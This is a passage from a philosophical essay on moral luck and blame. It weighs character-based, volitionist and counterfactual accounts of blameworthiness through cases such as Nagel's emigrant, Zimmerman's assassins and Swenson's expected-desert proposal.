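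Kauppinen finally limits his claim to *relational* blame, which he thinks depends on character in a way that *reactive* blame does not. Relational blame, an idea he takes from T. M. Scanlon, consists in withdrawing trust, affection or good will. Reactive blame consists of feelings such as resentment, which demand a response from the wrongdoer. A wife may stop resenting her husband's affair years before she trusts him again, which suggests that forgiving him involves giving up two kinds of blame. People may resent one cruel remark from a kind friend, but they don't usually end the friendship over it. Kauppinen's view is plausible, though relational blame can be hard to tell apart from prudence, since a person can stop relying on an absent-minded friend without blaming him.

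### Anger, contempt and a forgotten birthday

Unlike Hume, whose argument starts from acts, Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, starts from states of mind and from a saying of Jesus that puts causeless anger alongside murder. Most people agree that senseless or exaggerated anger deserves blame, yet nobody decides to become angry as they might decide to go out. Adams therefore gives up the common belief that people are accountable only for what is voluntary.

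Adams rejects the proposal that we should blame an angry man only for what he does in his anger. A self-righteous person's outward conduct may be exemplary, which leaves no bad act to blame him for, yet his self-righteousness is still offensive. Adams also rejects the proposal that we should blame people only for the earlier choices that led to a bad state of mind. A man who realises that he has been ungrateful to his parents will normally repent of the ingratitude itself, and it would be strange if he regretted only neglecting some exercise that would have made him grateful. Adams thinks even someone whose upbringing gave him evil beliefs can be blamed for them, because they are now part of who he is morally.

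Adams needs to explain why contempt can be a fault when a headache can't, since both are involuntary. Angela Smith, an American philosopher, answers this with what her doctoral thesis, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, calls the rational relations view. A state of mind belongs to a person, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if it is connected to her judgements in such a way that she can be asked to justify it. Contempt involves judging that someone is worth little, so it makes sense to ask for reasons. Scanlon calls attitudes of this kind *judgement-sensitive* and defines them by what an ideally rational person would do:

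*An attitude is judgement-sensitive if and only if an ideally rational person would have it when, and only when, she judged that there was sufficient reason for it.*

Fear, resentment and admiration meet this condition, but height and skin colour don't. In her main example, from a 2005 paper, Smith forgot a close friend's birthday. She hadn't chosen to forget, but she and her friend both felt she owed an apology. The lapse suggested the friendship mattered less to her than it should.

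The arguments for blame are strongest for attitudes towards particular people. Suppose a woman learns from a diary that her husband has despised her for twenty years and hidden it perfectly. She seems entitled to resent this, not merely to note a defect in him. Unlike Mendlow's neighbour, who had resolved to kill and formed a plan, the husband has no plan and has treated her well, so if he is to blame for anything, it is for his contempt.

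### Levy's case for choice

*The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (Levy 2005) argues that Adams and Smith show only that attitudes can be bad, not that people are to blame for them. Levy calls Adams and Smith *attributionists*, because they hold people responsible for whatever attitudes are properly theirs. He is a *volitionist*, who holds people responsible only for what they have chosen, directly or indirectly. Adams says he finds it strange to think someone thoroughly selfish without blaming that person. Levy replies that everyone already separates badness from blame in some cases, such as when a short-lived mental illness makes a person unpleasant.

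Levy's main example is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who reportedly became antisocial after an explosion in 1848 drove an iron rod through his skull. Scanlon holds that when such a change is permanent and the person doesn't reject his new attitudes, they are his and he is responsible for them. Levy thinks that Gage was disagreeable but not blameworthy. He adds a case in which a neuroscientist secretly changes a man's character for the worse by removing brain tissue, which she keeps in her fridge. If responsibility depends on permanence, whether the man is to blame today depends on whether she puts the tissue back tomorrow, which may depend on whether the fridge preserves it. This is a good objection to the permanence test, though an attributionist could drop the test and ask instead how the man acquired his attitudes.

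Levy also rejects the evidence from apologies. Someone who steps on a stranger's foot on a train says "Sorry, I lost my balance", which denies responsibility. When Smith told her friend how busy she had been, she was reassuring the friend that she still cared. Levy thinks Smith had nothing to confess unless she could reasonably have done something to remember. Asking people to justify their attitudes doesn't show that they were to blame either, because the request is forward-looking. It points out a fault and so gives them a chance to correct it.

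Smith and Scanlon stress that attitudes are in principle under the control of reason. Levy compares this to telling a driver whose steering wheel has come off that cars are in principle steerable. Real control also requires knowledge. If plants turned out to suffer when picked, gardeners who could not have known this would not have been cruel in any blameworthy sense.

Levy's view is convincing about Gage and the birthday, but harder to accept in the husband's case. If the husband's contempt developed without his choosing it and he never had a real opportunity to overcome it, Levy must treat it as a flaw for which he is not to blame. But contempt, unlike poor eyesight, includes a judgement about his wife, and she can reasonably object to that judgement without knowing how he came to make it.

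### Watson's two senses of responsibility

Gary Watson offers a way to accept something from both sides. As Levy explains, Watson distinguishes two kinds of responsibility:

- *Attributability*: conduct is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value.
- *Accountability*: a person is accountable for conduct if it is fair to impose sanctions on her for it, which requires that she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the wrong.

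The opportunity can be indirect. A doctor too incompetent to treat a patient properly can still be accountable if she could have declined the job. Attributability requires much less control, because a person's values can be hers even if she never had a chance to acquire better ones. Watson discusses Robert Harris, a murderer who had a brutal childhood. Harris's cruelty was clearly his own, but he may not have had a fair chance to become a different man.

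This distinction suggests that Adams and Smith are right about attributability and Levy about accountability, but neither side accepts that division. Levy denies that attributability is a kind of responsibility, while Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) defends a unified account of responsibility against David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three kinds. Part of this dispute is about what the word "responsibility" should cover, and part is a substantive disagreement about whether people can fairly resent someone who had no chance to be better, or can only think badly of him. Watson's terms help because they let someone answer the two questions about Harris separately.

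Blaming Judge Counterfactual could mean two things. If she is indifferent to justice, that reflects badly on her, which is blame in the attributability sense. Holding her accountable would also require that she had a fair chance to change. But blame in the attributability sense requires something to attribute to her, and so far there is only a counterfactual about her and a trait she has never displayed.

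### A hidden attitude and an undisplayed trait

Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, describes Ted, who hates people he sees as foreigners and wants to bomb a mosque. A CIA agent offers him $10,000 not to do it. Ted takes the money and paints his fence instead, but he hates Muslims as much as ever. Sarch thinks Ted is highly blameworthy morally, although he has committed no crime. Ted resembles Judge Counterfactual in that neither has done the bad thing, but Ted's hatred already affects what he thinks and wants, whereas the judge may never have had a corrupt thought.

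A judge who would take a bribe but has never been offered one may be *indifferent* or *brittle*. An indifferent judge already cares very little whether her decisions are fair, and has behaved well only because fairness has never required her to give anything up. A brittle judge sincerely cares about fairness but would stop caring if offered a large enough sum. Only the indifferent judge has a bad attitude before anyone offers a bribe.

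Adams's and Smith's arguments apply to the indifferent judge. Someone who knew her mind could ask her to justify caring so little, just as the wife could ask her husband to justify his contempt. The brittle judge has no such attitude to defend. If someone asks her today whether she may sell a verdict, she will sincerely say no. Smith could reply that a concern that gives way so easily must already be shallow, and that shallowness is an attitude. That may be true if the judge would calmly weigh justice against the money and choose the money. It is less plausible if she would panic, or if the offer itself would create her greed, as in a fink case.

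Kauppinen's version of Hume's view applies to the indifferent judge only if she has bad thoughts that manifest her character. Levy would blame either judge only for choices that made her corrupt or kept her that way. None of these arguments shows that the brittle judge is to blame for a trait that has never affected what she does, thinks or feels. Anyone who blames her for it would have to appeal to what she would do in other circumstances.

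### Yaffe on faulty responses to reasons

In *The Age of Culpability* (2018), a book about why the law should treat children leniently, Gideon Yaffe develops a position between blaming acts and blaming traits. On his view, a person is morally culpable for a wrongful act if the act manifests a fault in how she recognises, weighs or responds to the reasons against it. Criminal culpability has the same structure but concerns legal reasons. *Criminal Culpability*, a chapter on the theory, describes this as a fault in the person's dispositions for dealing with reasons.

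The theory therefore requires a wrongful act that manifests a faulty disposition. It isn't enough for the disposition to cause the act. In an old philosophical example, a man sets out by car to murder his uncle, and the thought makes him so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His murderous plan caused the death, but he didn't murder anyone. In a review of *The Age of Culpability*, De Marco reports that Yaffe distinguishes normal from deviant causes by what people can know, not by how the causes really work. De Marco expects many philosophers of action to reject this.

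An out-of-character crime is a good test of the theory. Suppose Nora has kept a charity's accounts honestly for thirty years. Then her brother becomes desperate to pay a gambling debt, and she takes £2,000 in unrecorded donations for him. She never does anything like it again. If a disposition is how someone usually deals with reasons, Nora's are excellent, so the theft manifests no fault and she isn't culpable, which can't be right. We could instead say that she was disposed, in those circumstances, to give her brother's debt more weight than the charity's claim to the money. That makes her culpable, but nearly every deliberate wrong manifests some disposition as narrow as that, so the word "disposition" adds little to saying that she weighed the reasons badly.

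In *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, Luvisotto and Roessler start from Thomas Hurka's example of a man who kicks a dog for the pleasure of hurting it. People call this vicious without asking whether he would do it again, so Hurka concludes that the judgement doesn't depend on a stable trait. Luvisotto and Roessler reply that we can still learn something about a person from a single act. It would sound very odd if a committee awarded a sergeant a medal for bravery but noted that this implied nothing about him as a man. They suggest that character is patchier than philosophers have supposed, so that someone can be generous in some settings and mean in others. They leave aside the stronger claim, from social psychology, that situations rather than character explain how people behave.

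This seems a better description of Nora. Her theft shows that loyalty to her family can override her honesty, which is a fact about her even if it happens only once. It was presumably true of her before her brother got into debt, but on Yaffe's view it didn't make her culpable until she acted on it. An equally loyal colleague without a brother in debt has the same fault but isn't culpable for anything.

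In his review of *The Age of Culpability* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Husak thinks that Yaffe's theory needs a further condition. A man who has heard racist propaganda all his life may respond badly to reasons although nobody could have expected him to do better. Husak would blame him only if he was also culpable for the fault in his reasoning. Yaffe answers that this leads to a regress, because the man would then need to be culpable for something earlier, and so on. The regress does follow if each fault has to come from an earlier culpable one, but not if the extra condition is just that the man had a fair chance to do better, which is roughly what Watson requires for accountability.

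### Character and choice in the criminal law

Finkelstein, in *Excuses and Dispositions in Criminal Law*, asks whether criminal law judges only what a defendant did or also the motives and traits behind it. Legal theorists have given two main answers. On *choice theories*, which owe much to H. L. A. Hart, an offender deserves punishment because he chose to break the law when he had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. On *character theories*, he deserves it because his crime shows a bad character. George Fletcher defended a version of this in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), arguing that what an offender deserves depends on what kind of person he is, and that excuses work by blocking the inference from his act to his character.

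Choice and character theories often agree. A bank clerk who hands over money because a robber is holding a gun to her child's head has a good excuse under both, since she had no fair opportunity to refuse and giving in reveals nothing bad about her character. The theories disagree about Nora, whose theft was out of character. A choice theorist can say that she is fully responsible because she knew what she was doing and could have stopped. A character theorist has to call her less culpable than a habitual thief, or argue that the theft shows a real defect in her character. Courts often give lighter sentences to people with a good record, which fits a character theory, but they don't acquit them.

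People like Ted are a more serious problem for character theories. If bad character is the basis of desert, it is unclear why the state must wait for a crime before punishing someone. Fletcher answered that respect for privacy and the rule of law confines courts to what the criminal act reveals. Sarch doubts that such practical limits are enough. Ted might credibly confess his hatred without anyone prying, and it would still seem wrong to punish him for it. In another version of the case, Ted can't obtain explosives and sprays anti-Muslim slurs on a public building instead. Sarch thinks he is culpable for that offence, but less culpable than his willingness to bomb a mosque would suggest. In criminal law, culpability depends on how much disregard for others an act manifests, not on how much the offender has.

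On theories like Yaffe's and Sarch's, culpability doesn't depend on choice alone, because two people can make the same choice and reveal different attitudes. Antill argues in a *Yale Law Journal* note that if culpability depends on how people respond to reasons, someone who does a thing on purpose will frequently be less culpable than someone who does it recklessly or negligently. A man who races through a crowded street for fun doesn't intend to kill anyone, but he may care far less about human life than a son who intentionally ends his dying father's life at his father's request. The Model Penal Code normally treats purpose as worse than recklessness, so on Antill's argument it will often punish people out of proportion to their culpability.

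### Parfit's Clare

Nora's case contrasts a bad act with a good record. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a wrong act that comes from a good disposition. Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to an unfortunate stranger. She loves her child, so she helps him. Parfit supposes that consequentialism is true, so everyone ought to do whatever has the best results. On that assumption, Clare acts wrongly, and she knows it. But children do much better with parents who love them, and nobody can love a child deeply and also set that love aside whenever a stranger could gain more. It would therefore be wrong for Clare to make herself love her child less. Parfit calls what she does *blameless wrongdoing*.

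Most non-consequentialists will deny that Clare did anything wrong, since they think parents may favour their own children. The case is easy to adapt for them: a mother might lie to the police to protect a son who has badly hurt someone. The lie is wrong, but it comes from a love she was right to have, and many people would blame her less than they would blame a stranger who told the same lie for money.

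Saying that Clare isn't to blame at all is a further step. Nobody forced her to help her child. Parfit answers that she would have acted differently only if she had had different motives, and that it would have been wrong for her to have them. If that were always a complete excuse, it would also clear the leader in Kavka's paradox, who rightly makes himself willing to retaliate and then kills millions of people. More plausibly, a good disposition reduces blame for the wrongs it leads to, but does so less as the wrongs get worse.

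Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, separates blame from wrongness in a different way, arguing that a person can be blameworthy for an act that isn't wrong if she ought to have believed it was. This argument can't exonerate Clare, because she correctly believes that she is acting wrongly. But Khoury also holds that we can assess responsibility by comparing a person's quality of will, which depends on what she cares about, with the quality of will she ought to have had. Clare does well on that comparison, since she ought to love her child as she does.

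Clare's case also exposes an ambiguity in Yaffe's theory. If consequentialism is true, she gave the stranger's need too little weight, so her act seems to manifest a faulty response to reasons. Yet this way of weighing reasons is the best one for her to have. Whether she is culpable depends on whether a disposition is faulty because it leads someone to weigh reasons wrongly in the case at hand or because it would be better not to have it.

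### How knowledge of character changes blame

Hume claimed to describe how people blame one another, and psychologists have tested his account. Some think character matters to blame only as evidence of a wrongdoer's intentions. If a customer leaves a shop without paying, a reputation for dishonesty suggests that she did it deliberately. Others think people blame bad character directly, even when it has nothing to do with the offence. Murray, O'Neill and colleagues compared these explanations in three experiments, reported in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*.

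In the first study, 151 people read that Jim had, either deliberately or by accident, taken his roommate Bob's ice cream or spoiled a television programme for him. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much Bob should blame him. They then learned something about Jim's character, for instance that he was usually honest or usually dishonest, and could revise their judgement on a scale from −3 to +3. Learning of a vice raised blame by 1.76 points on average, and learning of a virtue lowered it by 0.52. If character mattered only as evidence of intention, it should have made little difference, because participants already knew what Jim had intended.

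The second experiment, with 159 people, varied whether the trait was relevant to the wrong. Relevant traits such as selfishness changed blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction. Irrelevant ones such as poor hygiene changed it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Participants had rated the two kinds of vice as equally undesirable, so they weren't simply blaming Jim for being unpleasant.

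In the third experiment, 351 people read that Jim took the ice cream deliberately and rated how far this reflected the kind of person he was "deep down inside". These ratings accounted for part of the effect of character on blame. The researchers did not detect any such role for judgements about his intentions. Other experiments are less favourable to Hume. Murray and colleagues cite work by their co-author Justin Sytsma in which character stopped affecting blame once people knew the agent's motives and intentions.

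The results suggest that people treat character as part of what makes an act blameworthy, and not only as evidence about the act. This doesn't fit neatly with the first experiment, where blame changed about as much when Jim had acted by accident, although an accident shows nothing about his honesty. The offences were also minor. The same test would be hard to run with a serious crime because, as Murray and colleagues point out, hardly anyone would believe that a truly kind man had murdered his roommate's cat just once.

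The experiments fit Kauppinen's version of Hume better than the Character View, on which people are to blame only for their traits. An irrelevant vice made almost no difference to how much blame participants thought Jim deserved, and a relevant one mattered insofar as his act expressed it. But participants were judging how much Bob should blame Jim for what he had done, and were not asked about a dishonest roommate who had never taken anything.

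## The argument that people are to blame for what they would have done

The arguments for blaming people's characters and attitudes give little reason to blame the brittle judge, whose sincere concern for fairness would give way only if someone offered her enough money. Defenders of the counterfactual view blame her for what she would do if she got that offer. They start from a principle about luck, and their usual example comes from Nagel.

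A man living in Germany in the 1930s collaborates with the Nazis and does terrible things. Another man has exactly the same dispositions, but in 1929 his company transfers him to Argentina, where he leads a quiet and harmless life. Had he stayed, he would have collaborated too. This is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the story. In Nagel's own version, which Spelman (2010), in *A Virtue Theoretic Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, quotes, the emigrant leaves in 1930 and might otherwise have become an officer in a concentration camp. If neither man had any say in where his company sent him, the argument runs as follows:

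1. The collaborator is gravely blameworthy.
2. The emigrant would freely have done the same things in Germany, so the two men differ only in ways that neither of them controlled.
3. If two people differ only in ways that neither of them controlled, they are equally blameworthy.
4. Therefore, the emigrant is as blameworthy as the collaborator.

The third premise is the comparative control principle, applied to blame. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it leaves open what makes the emigrant blameworthy. He didn't collaborate and never planned to. Hanna considers what else might count against him, such as that he tends to defer to authority and is easy to manipulate or coerce. These are faults, but they don't make a man as bad as a Nazi collaborator. So anyone who thinks the emigrant is equally to blame seems to have to say that he is to blame because of what he would have done. Hanna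 calls this move the counterfactual gambit.

### George and Georg

Michael Zimmerman worked out the most thorough version of the view in "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002). He imagines two assassins, George and Georg, whose mental and physical lives are identical up to the moment they fire. George kills his target, but Georg's bullet hits a bird instead. Zimmerman holds that George is responsible for more things than Georg but is no more blameworthy. In another version, a truck blocks Georg's line of sight and he never fires. Zimmerman still thinks the two are equally blameworthy, because Georg would freely have killed his target if the truck had not been there.

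Georg has at least plotted a murder, so he can be blamed for that. The emigrant has not planned, intended or attempted anything blameworthy. Zimmerman accepts this and says that the emigrant is responsible to the same degree as the collaborator, but that the scope of his responsibility is zero. On his view, the emigrant is responsible *tout court* (simply responsible) without being responsible for anything.

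Zimmerman distinguishes what a person is blameworthy *for* from what she is blameworthy *in virtue of*. Judge Actual is blameworthy for taking a bribe, in virtue of facts such as her taking it freely and knowing it was wrong. Every blameworthy person is blameworthy in virtue of some fact about her. The emigrant is blameworthy in virtue of the fact that he would freely have committed the collaborator's wrongs in the collaborator's place. That fact makes his moral record worse, even though he has done nothing that he is blameworthy for.

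Some critics deny that anyone can be responsible without being responsible for something. How convincing this is depends partly on what blame is. If blaming someone is making a judgement about his moral ledger, as Zimmerman thinks, the ledger could perhaps contain an entry that doesn't correspond to any act. Responsibility without an act is harder to accept if blaming someone means demanding something of him. The collaborator can apologise to the neighbours he informed on. The emigrant could be ashamed of what he would have done, but he has done nothing that he could apologise to anyone for.

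Zimmerman is judging how much blame the emigrant deserves, not the emigrant's character. Spelman explains that Zimmerman divides moral judgements into three kinds. *Aretaic* judgements concern virtue and vice, and *deontic* judgements concern right and wrong acts. *Hypological* judgements, a word Zimmerman coined from the Greek for being held accountable, concern how much praise or blame a person deserves. If a man is a coward through bad luck, Zimmerman would count his cowardice in an aretaic judgement of him but not in a hypological one. Zimmerman's claim about the emigrant is hypological and would hold even if collaborating would have been out of character.

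### From circumstances to traits

People have little more control over how they were brought up than over where a company sends them, so Zimmerman extends the argument to traits. Georg may have spared Henrik because he was too timid to shoot, too thick-skinned to be upset by Henrik's insults, or deaf and unable to hear them. If Georg had no control over this trait and would freely have killed Henrik without it, Zimmerman considers him as responsible as George. On this view, as Hartman explains, a timid man who walks away from an insult can be praiseworthy for doing so and also blameworthy because he would freely have attacked the speaker if he had grown up hot-tempered.

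In *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, Hartman applies Zimmerman's view to five women who differ only through luck. On this view, all five are equally blameworthy.

| Woman | What happens | What she is responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | She drives home drunk, hits the kerb and kills a pedestrian | Driving drunk and the death |
| Merely Reckless | She drives home drunk and hits the kerb, but nobody is there | Driving drunk |
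| No Start | She gets into her car drunk, but the engine won't start | Forming the intention to drive drunk |
| Works Tonight | She has to work, so she misses the party and the drive home | Nothing |
| Scarred Childhood | She never drives drunk, because a drunk driver killed her father | Nothing |

Many people will agree that Killer and Merely Reckless are equally to blame, and some will add No Start, who had made up her mind to drive. Scarred Childhood is much harder to include. How Works Tonight would have acted at the party at least depends on what she is like now. Scarred Childhood, as she is now, would not drive drunk even if she had the chance. The counterfactual that counts against her is that she would have driven drunk if she had become a different sort of person. It is strange to blame her for the conduct of someone she never became, especially when her father's death kept her from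 becoming that person.

Zimmerman can't easily stop before this point, since the difference between Scarred Childhood and the other cases is as much a matter of luck as the presence of a truck or an evening shift. He even extends the view to a world in which past events and the laws of nature determine everything people do. Georg could be blameworthy in that world because he would freely have killed Henrik if his history had been different.

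The extension has one limit. Some traits may be essential to a person, meaning that the person could not exist without them. If timidity were essential to Georg, it would make no sense to ask what *he* would have done without it, and he would escape the blame. Zimmerman denies that timidity or a thick skin is essential to anyone, but he accepts that other traits might be, and so concedes that luck's role in responsibility "may not be entirely eliminable".

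### Richards, and Enoch and Marmor

Norvin Richards agrees with Zimmerman that the emigrant deserves what the collaborator deserves, but for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people should ultimately be judged by their characters, which their actions in various circumstances would show. So what the emigrant would have done matters because it would have shown a lasting trait. It is less clear on this view that a single out-of-character lapse should count against him if it never happened.

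Enoch and Marmor also think that luck in circumstances can't affect blameworthiness, but they reject theories that ground blame in character, because such theories make people responsible for traits they never controlled. They describe a friend who is always late despite making every reasonable effort to be on time. We can regret this about her, and stop relying on her, without condemning her. They think luck in traits is no longer a worry once it is clear that traits don't themselves make people blameworthy. Hanna disagrees, because traits also influence what people do. Someone who can't swim won't rescue a drowning baby. That kind of luck remains even if we can't blame a person for being unable to swim, and Hanna thinks that removing it requires a counterfactual about what the person would have done.

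### Whether acts are only evidence

Anyone who holds that the two men in Nagel's example are equally to blame must explain why almost everybody thinks the collaborator is worse. Richards attributes this to ignorance, since a person's acts are often the best evidence of what she would do. Enoch and Marmor give the same explanation and add an argument for it. People think worse of someone the closer he comes to a wrong. White, who was determined to kill Orange until Green got there first, seems worse than the emigrant. This would be puzzling if people were judged only by their acts, since neither man committed the wrong, but it makes sense if they are judged by what they would have done, because coming close to a crime is good evidence that someone would have gone through with it.

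Enoch and Marmor recognise another possibility, that people who come closer to a wrong usually have more bad intentions and have taken more preparatory steps. They think they can construct cases that exclude this, but White's isn't one, because he had resolved to kill a man. A better test would be someone who came close to a wrong without any bad intention, such as a second emigrant whose transfer arrived the week before the local Nazis were going to offer him a post he would have accepted. We can be more confident about what he would have done than about what the man who left in 1929 would have done. But few people would condemn him as they condemn White. This suggests that White's intention counts against him in its own right.

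Ignorance also can't be the whole explanation, because people are not completely ignorant of what they would have done. Enoch and Marmor themselves say we may well suspect that most of us would have collaborated under the Nazis. Suppose a woman thinks it 70% likely that she would have. If people are as blameworthy for what they would have done as for what they do, she should think it 70% likely that she is as blameworthy as a collaborator, and that ought to trouble her badly. People who suspect this of themselves usually feel humbled, or relieved that they were never tested, but they don't feel guilty about crimes they had no part in. Richards could say they ought to feel worse than they do, but he would then be correcting the ordinary reaction rather than explaining it.

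Enoch and Marmor have a further explanation for cases in which everyone is sure of the facts. Debbie sees a child drowning and risks her life to save him. Edward would have done the same, but he wasn't on the beach that morning. There is still good reason to celebrate only Debbie, because part of the purpose of public praise is to give people an example to follow, and that requires an actual rescue. They suggest that Edward would be childish to resent this, because an adult shouldn't need the reassurance a parent gives a child whose sister happened to get the chance to be good.

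This is a sensible account of medals, and similar reasoning explains why no court should punish the emigrant. But it concerns how to treat people, whereas the feeling that the collaborator is worse seems to be about the man himself. Richards, Enoch and Marmor have shown how that feeling could be a mistake, but whether it is one depends on the argument from luck.

### Control without comparison

The argument depends mainly on the comparative control principle. Hanna's reason for denying that this principle follows from the simpler control principle applies to the assassins as well as to Thomson's judges. George controlled whether he committed a murder, and Georg, whose view the truck blocked, controlled his plans and intentions. If we judge each man only for those things, we judge them differently because there is more to George's discredit.

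Zimmerman says that someone like Georg shouldn't "pat himself on the back" when luck kept him from murder. Hanna agrees that Georg deserves no credit for killing nobody. He claims only that Georg lacks something that would count heavily against him. Georg lacks it only because of the truck, but the control principle restricts what people can be judged for and doesn't require them all to have had the same chances of doing wrong. People can still control which option they take, even though they often can't control which options they have.

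Hanna seems right that the comparative principle doesn't follow, though it might still be true. Ordinary cases make it attractive, such as that of the two careful drivers, only one of whom has a dog run out in front of him. The drivers actually did the same thing, but the collaborator chose to serve the Nazis and the emigrant never faced that choice. The argument's second premise is true only if we can ignore this difference on the grounds that the emigrant *would* have chosen the same way.

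Hartman makes this explicit when he describes the idea of fairness behind Zimmerman's view as covering people who are "actually or subjunctively exactly alike", which means that they either did the same thing or would have done. Someone can accept the principle for people who are actually alike, as the drivers are, and reject it for people who are alike only in what they would have done. The case of the drivers is no reason to accept the wider principle. The argument about the emigrant needs that wider principle, which already treats what people would have done as equivalent to what they did. Anyone who doubts that unperformed acts count will doubt the principle for the same reason.

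### The danger of excusing everyone

Someone who keeps both control principles could deny that the emigrant is gravely blameworthy, since he harmed nobody, but would then have to deny that the collaborator is too. This is because the principles imply that the two men are equally blameworthy. Hanna points out that the same reasoning applies to every wrongdoer. For any wrong that someone commits, we can describe a counterpart who would have committed it if luck had not prevented him. If the counterpart is not blameworthy to a given degree, and luck can't make a difference, the wrongdoer isn't either. No one would then be blameworthy to any degree for anything they did.

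We could instead treat the two men as equals by raising the emigrant's blame to the collaborator's level. Hanna reports Fritz McDonald's suggestion that we could start from the fact that collaborators are gravely blameworthy and infer that the emigrant is too. But someone else could start from the fact that people who never collaborated are not gravely blameworthy and infer that the collaborator isn't either. Both starting points are plausible. To justify raising the emigrant's blame instead of lowering the collaborator's, a defender needs a fact about the emigrant that is bad enough, and the obvious candidate is that he would have collaborated if he had stayed.

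The three main options are therefore to accept that people are to blame in virtue of what they would have done, to deny that anyone is to blame for what they do, or to give up the comparative principle. Giving up the comparative principle seems to have the fewest drawbacks, since it keeps the control principle and fits what most people think about the collaborator and the emigrant. It also avoids disputes over which counterfactuals are true and which of them could count against a person. Zimmerman rejects this option because he thinks it would be unfair.

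### The appeal to fairness

In 1988 Zimmerman wrote that it seems unfair to blame the collaborator more than the other man, because neither controlled what distinguishes them. He leaned towards answering that life is unfair, though he was uneasy with that answer. He later used the counterfactual view to remove most of the unfairness. Hanna considers several interpretations of the complaint of unfairness and finds none convincing.

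It could mean that people who blame the collaborator more are using an unfair standard. A standard is unfair if people apply it inconsistently or if it depends on something irrelevant. But judging people by what they freely do applies one standard to both men. Hartman adds that opponents of moral luck can't simply assert that the collaborator's actual conduct depends on irrelevant luck, because the dispute is about which factors are relevant.

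Hanna questions one possible version of the complaint, that blameworthiness is distributed unfairly, as wealth is when one of two equally deserving people is much poorer. Hanna doubts that blameworthiness can be distributed at all. People can distribute blame, fairly or unfairly depending on who deserves it, but nobody distributes blameworthiness. It would also be odd to say that someone had earned or deserved her blameworthiness.

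A third interpretation is that people have unequal opportunities to do well or badly. Zimmerman once even said that the world is unjust to things that are not free, including inanimate ones, because they never get the chance to deserve praise or blame. Hanna replies that this inequality isn't obviously unfair. If someone happens to walk past a drowning baby and becomes a hero by saving it, a person who was never near the water has no grievance. Even if it was unfair that the collaborator faced a harder test than the emigrant, it may still be fair to judge him by how he responded to it. Hanna adapts this point from Robert Nozick, who argued that the basis for what people deserve need not itself be deserved.

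The third interpretation still has some merit. The collaborator's situation was hard, and anyone who has never faced one like it should be slow to feel superior to him. That may be a reason for pity, or for a lighter sentence. Saying that he did nothing worse than the man in Argentina is a further claim.

Hartman argues that fairness can't justify Zimmerman's position in any case, because the position doesn't eliminate all luck. A completely fair morality, in the sense that Bernard Williams described and rejected, would give everyone the same opportunity to deserve praise and avoid blame, whatever their genes, upbringing or circumstances. Hartman thinks a person could satisfy this condition only by creating herself out of nothing, which is impossible. Galen Strawson concludes from similar requirements that nobody can be morally responsible for anything. Nagel accepts the requirements but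 still believes that people are responsible, which leaves him with a paradox.

Zimmerman wants to avoid both results, so he has to allow luck in essential traits. But if Georg escapes blame because some peaceable trait is essential to him, he is just as lucky as if a truck had blocked his view. If luck with the truck is unfair, luck with the trait seems unfair too. Zimmerman could answer that removing most unfairness is better than removing none. That would be a good reason to adopt a policy such as a tax reform, but it is weaker support for a claim about what people deserve. He argues from the general principle that "luck is irrelevant to moral responsibility", and if luck is sometimes relevant, the principle is false as it stands. He would then need some other reason to think that luck is irrelevant in cases like the truck or a transfer to Argentina.

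### Equal expected desert

Roger Crisp and Philip Swenson try to answer the complaint about unequal opportunity without blaming people for what they would have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp proposes that people deserve more praise for getting a harder choice right and less blame for getting it wrong. The collaborator faced a worse temptation than the emigrant but also had the chance to earn more moral credit.

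Swenson turned this into a claim about expected values. Alice and Claire each take a walk along a river. Alice comes across a drowning child and rescues him. Claire meets nobody, though she would probably have rescued a child if she had seen one. Suppose Alice had a 90% chance of carrying out the rescue, that the rescue earns her 10 units of praise, and that failing to rescue the child would have earned her 90 units of blame. Before she acted, the expected value of what she would deserve was

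0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 9 − 9 = 0.

Claire had no opportunity to earn praise or blame, so her expected value was also zero. Neither woman had an unfair advantage. Alice ends up ahead because of what she freely did with her opportunity.

In general, if *p* is the chance that a person will do the right thing, *a* is the praise for doing it and *b* is the blame for failing, the opportunity is fair in this sense when

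*pa* = (1 − *p*)*b*.

We can apply this to the collaborator with invented figures. If he had only a 10% chance of refusing to serve the Nazis, refusal might have earned him 90 units of praise and collaboration 10 units of blame. His expected value is again zero, the same as the emigrant's. But he did collaborate, so he now stands at −10 and the emigrant at 0. We can then say that the collaborator is worse without saying that the emigrant had an unfair advantage. The idea resembles Lewis's lottery, in which two gunmen face the same expected sentence but serve different ones. Its advantage over the lottery is that a free choice settles the result, rather than the path of a bullet.

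The encyclopedia raises an objection that draws on work by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless. A person can be blameworthy for missing an opportunity without making any choice about it. A man who walks along the same river lost in thought, and fails to notice the drowning child he should have seen, deserves some blame, while Claire deserves none. But he didn't exercise his agency at all, so he didn't exercise it badly. He differs from Claire in that there was a child in the water when he passed, which is luck. The proposal therefore seems to violate the comparative control principle in such cases. The encyclopedia suggests that the proposal is better understood as a way of making moral luck fair than as a way of eliminating it, and Swenson accepts that the difference may be one of terminology.

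Another problem arises when someone is very likely to do wrong. Thomson stipulates that both her judges *would* take a bribe. If that means the chance of refusal is zero, the equation holds only if taking the bribe deserves no blame, so Judge Actual would be blameless. Swenson could reply that a free choice always leaves some chance of doing the right thing. But if Judge Actual had a 1% chance of refusing, the praise for refusing would have to be 99 times as great as the blame for accepting. It isn't clear why the difference should be so large. Crisp's idea is plausible when the difficulty comes from outside, as when the Gestapo threatens a man's children unless he informs on his neighbours. It is much less plausible when a judge finds a bribe hard to refuse only because she is greedy.

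## Which unperformed acts could count against a person

Defenders of the counterfactual view, who hold that people can be to blame for what they would have done, need a rule for which unperformed acts count. A man who would have joined the Nazis in Berlin might, in other circumstances, have joined the resistance or robbed a train. The rule must count enough of these acts to cancel the effects of luck without making everyone guilty of everything.

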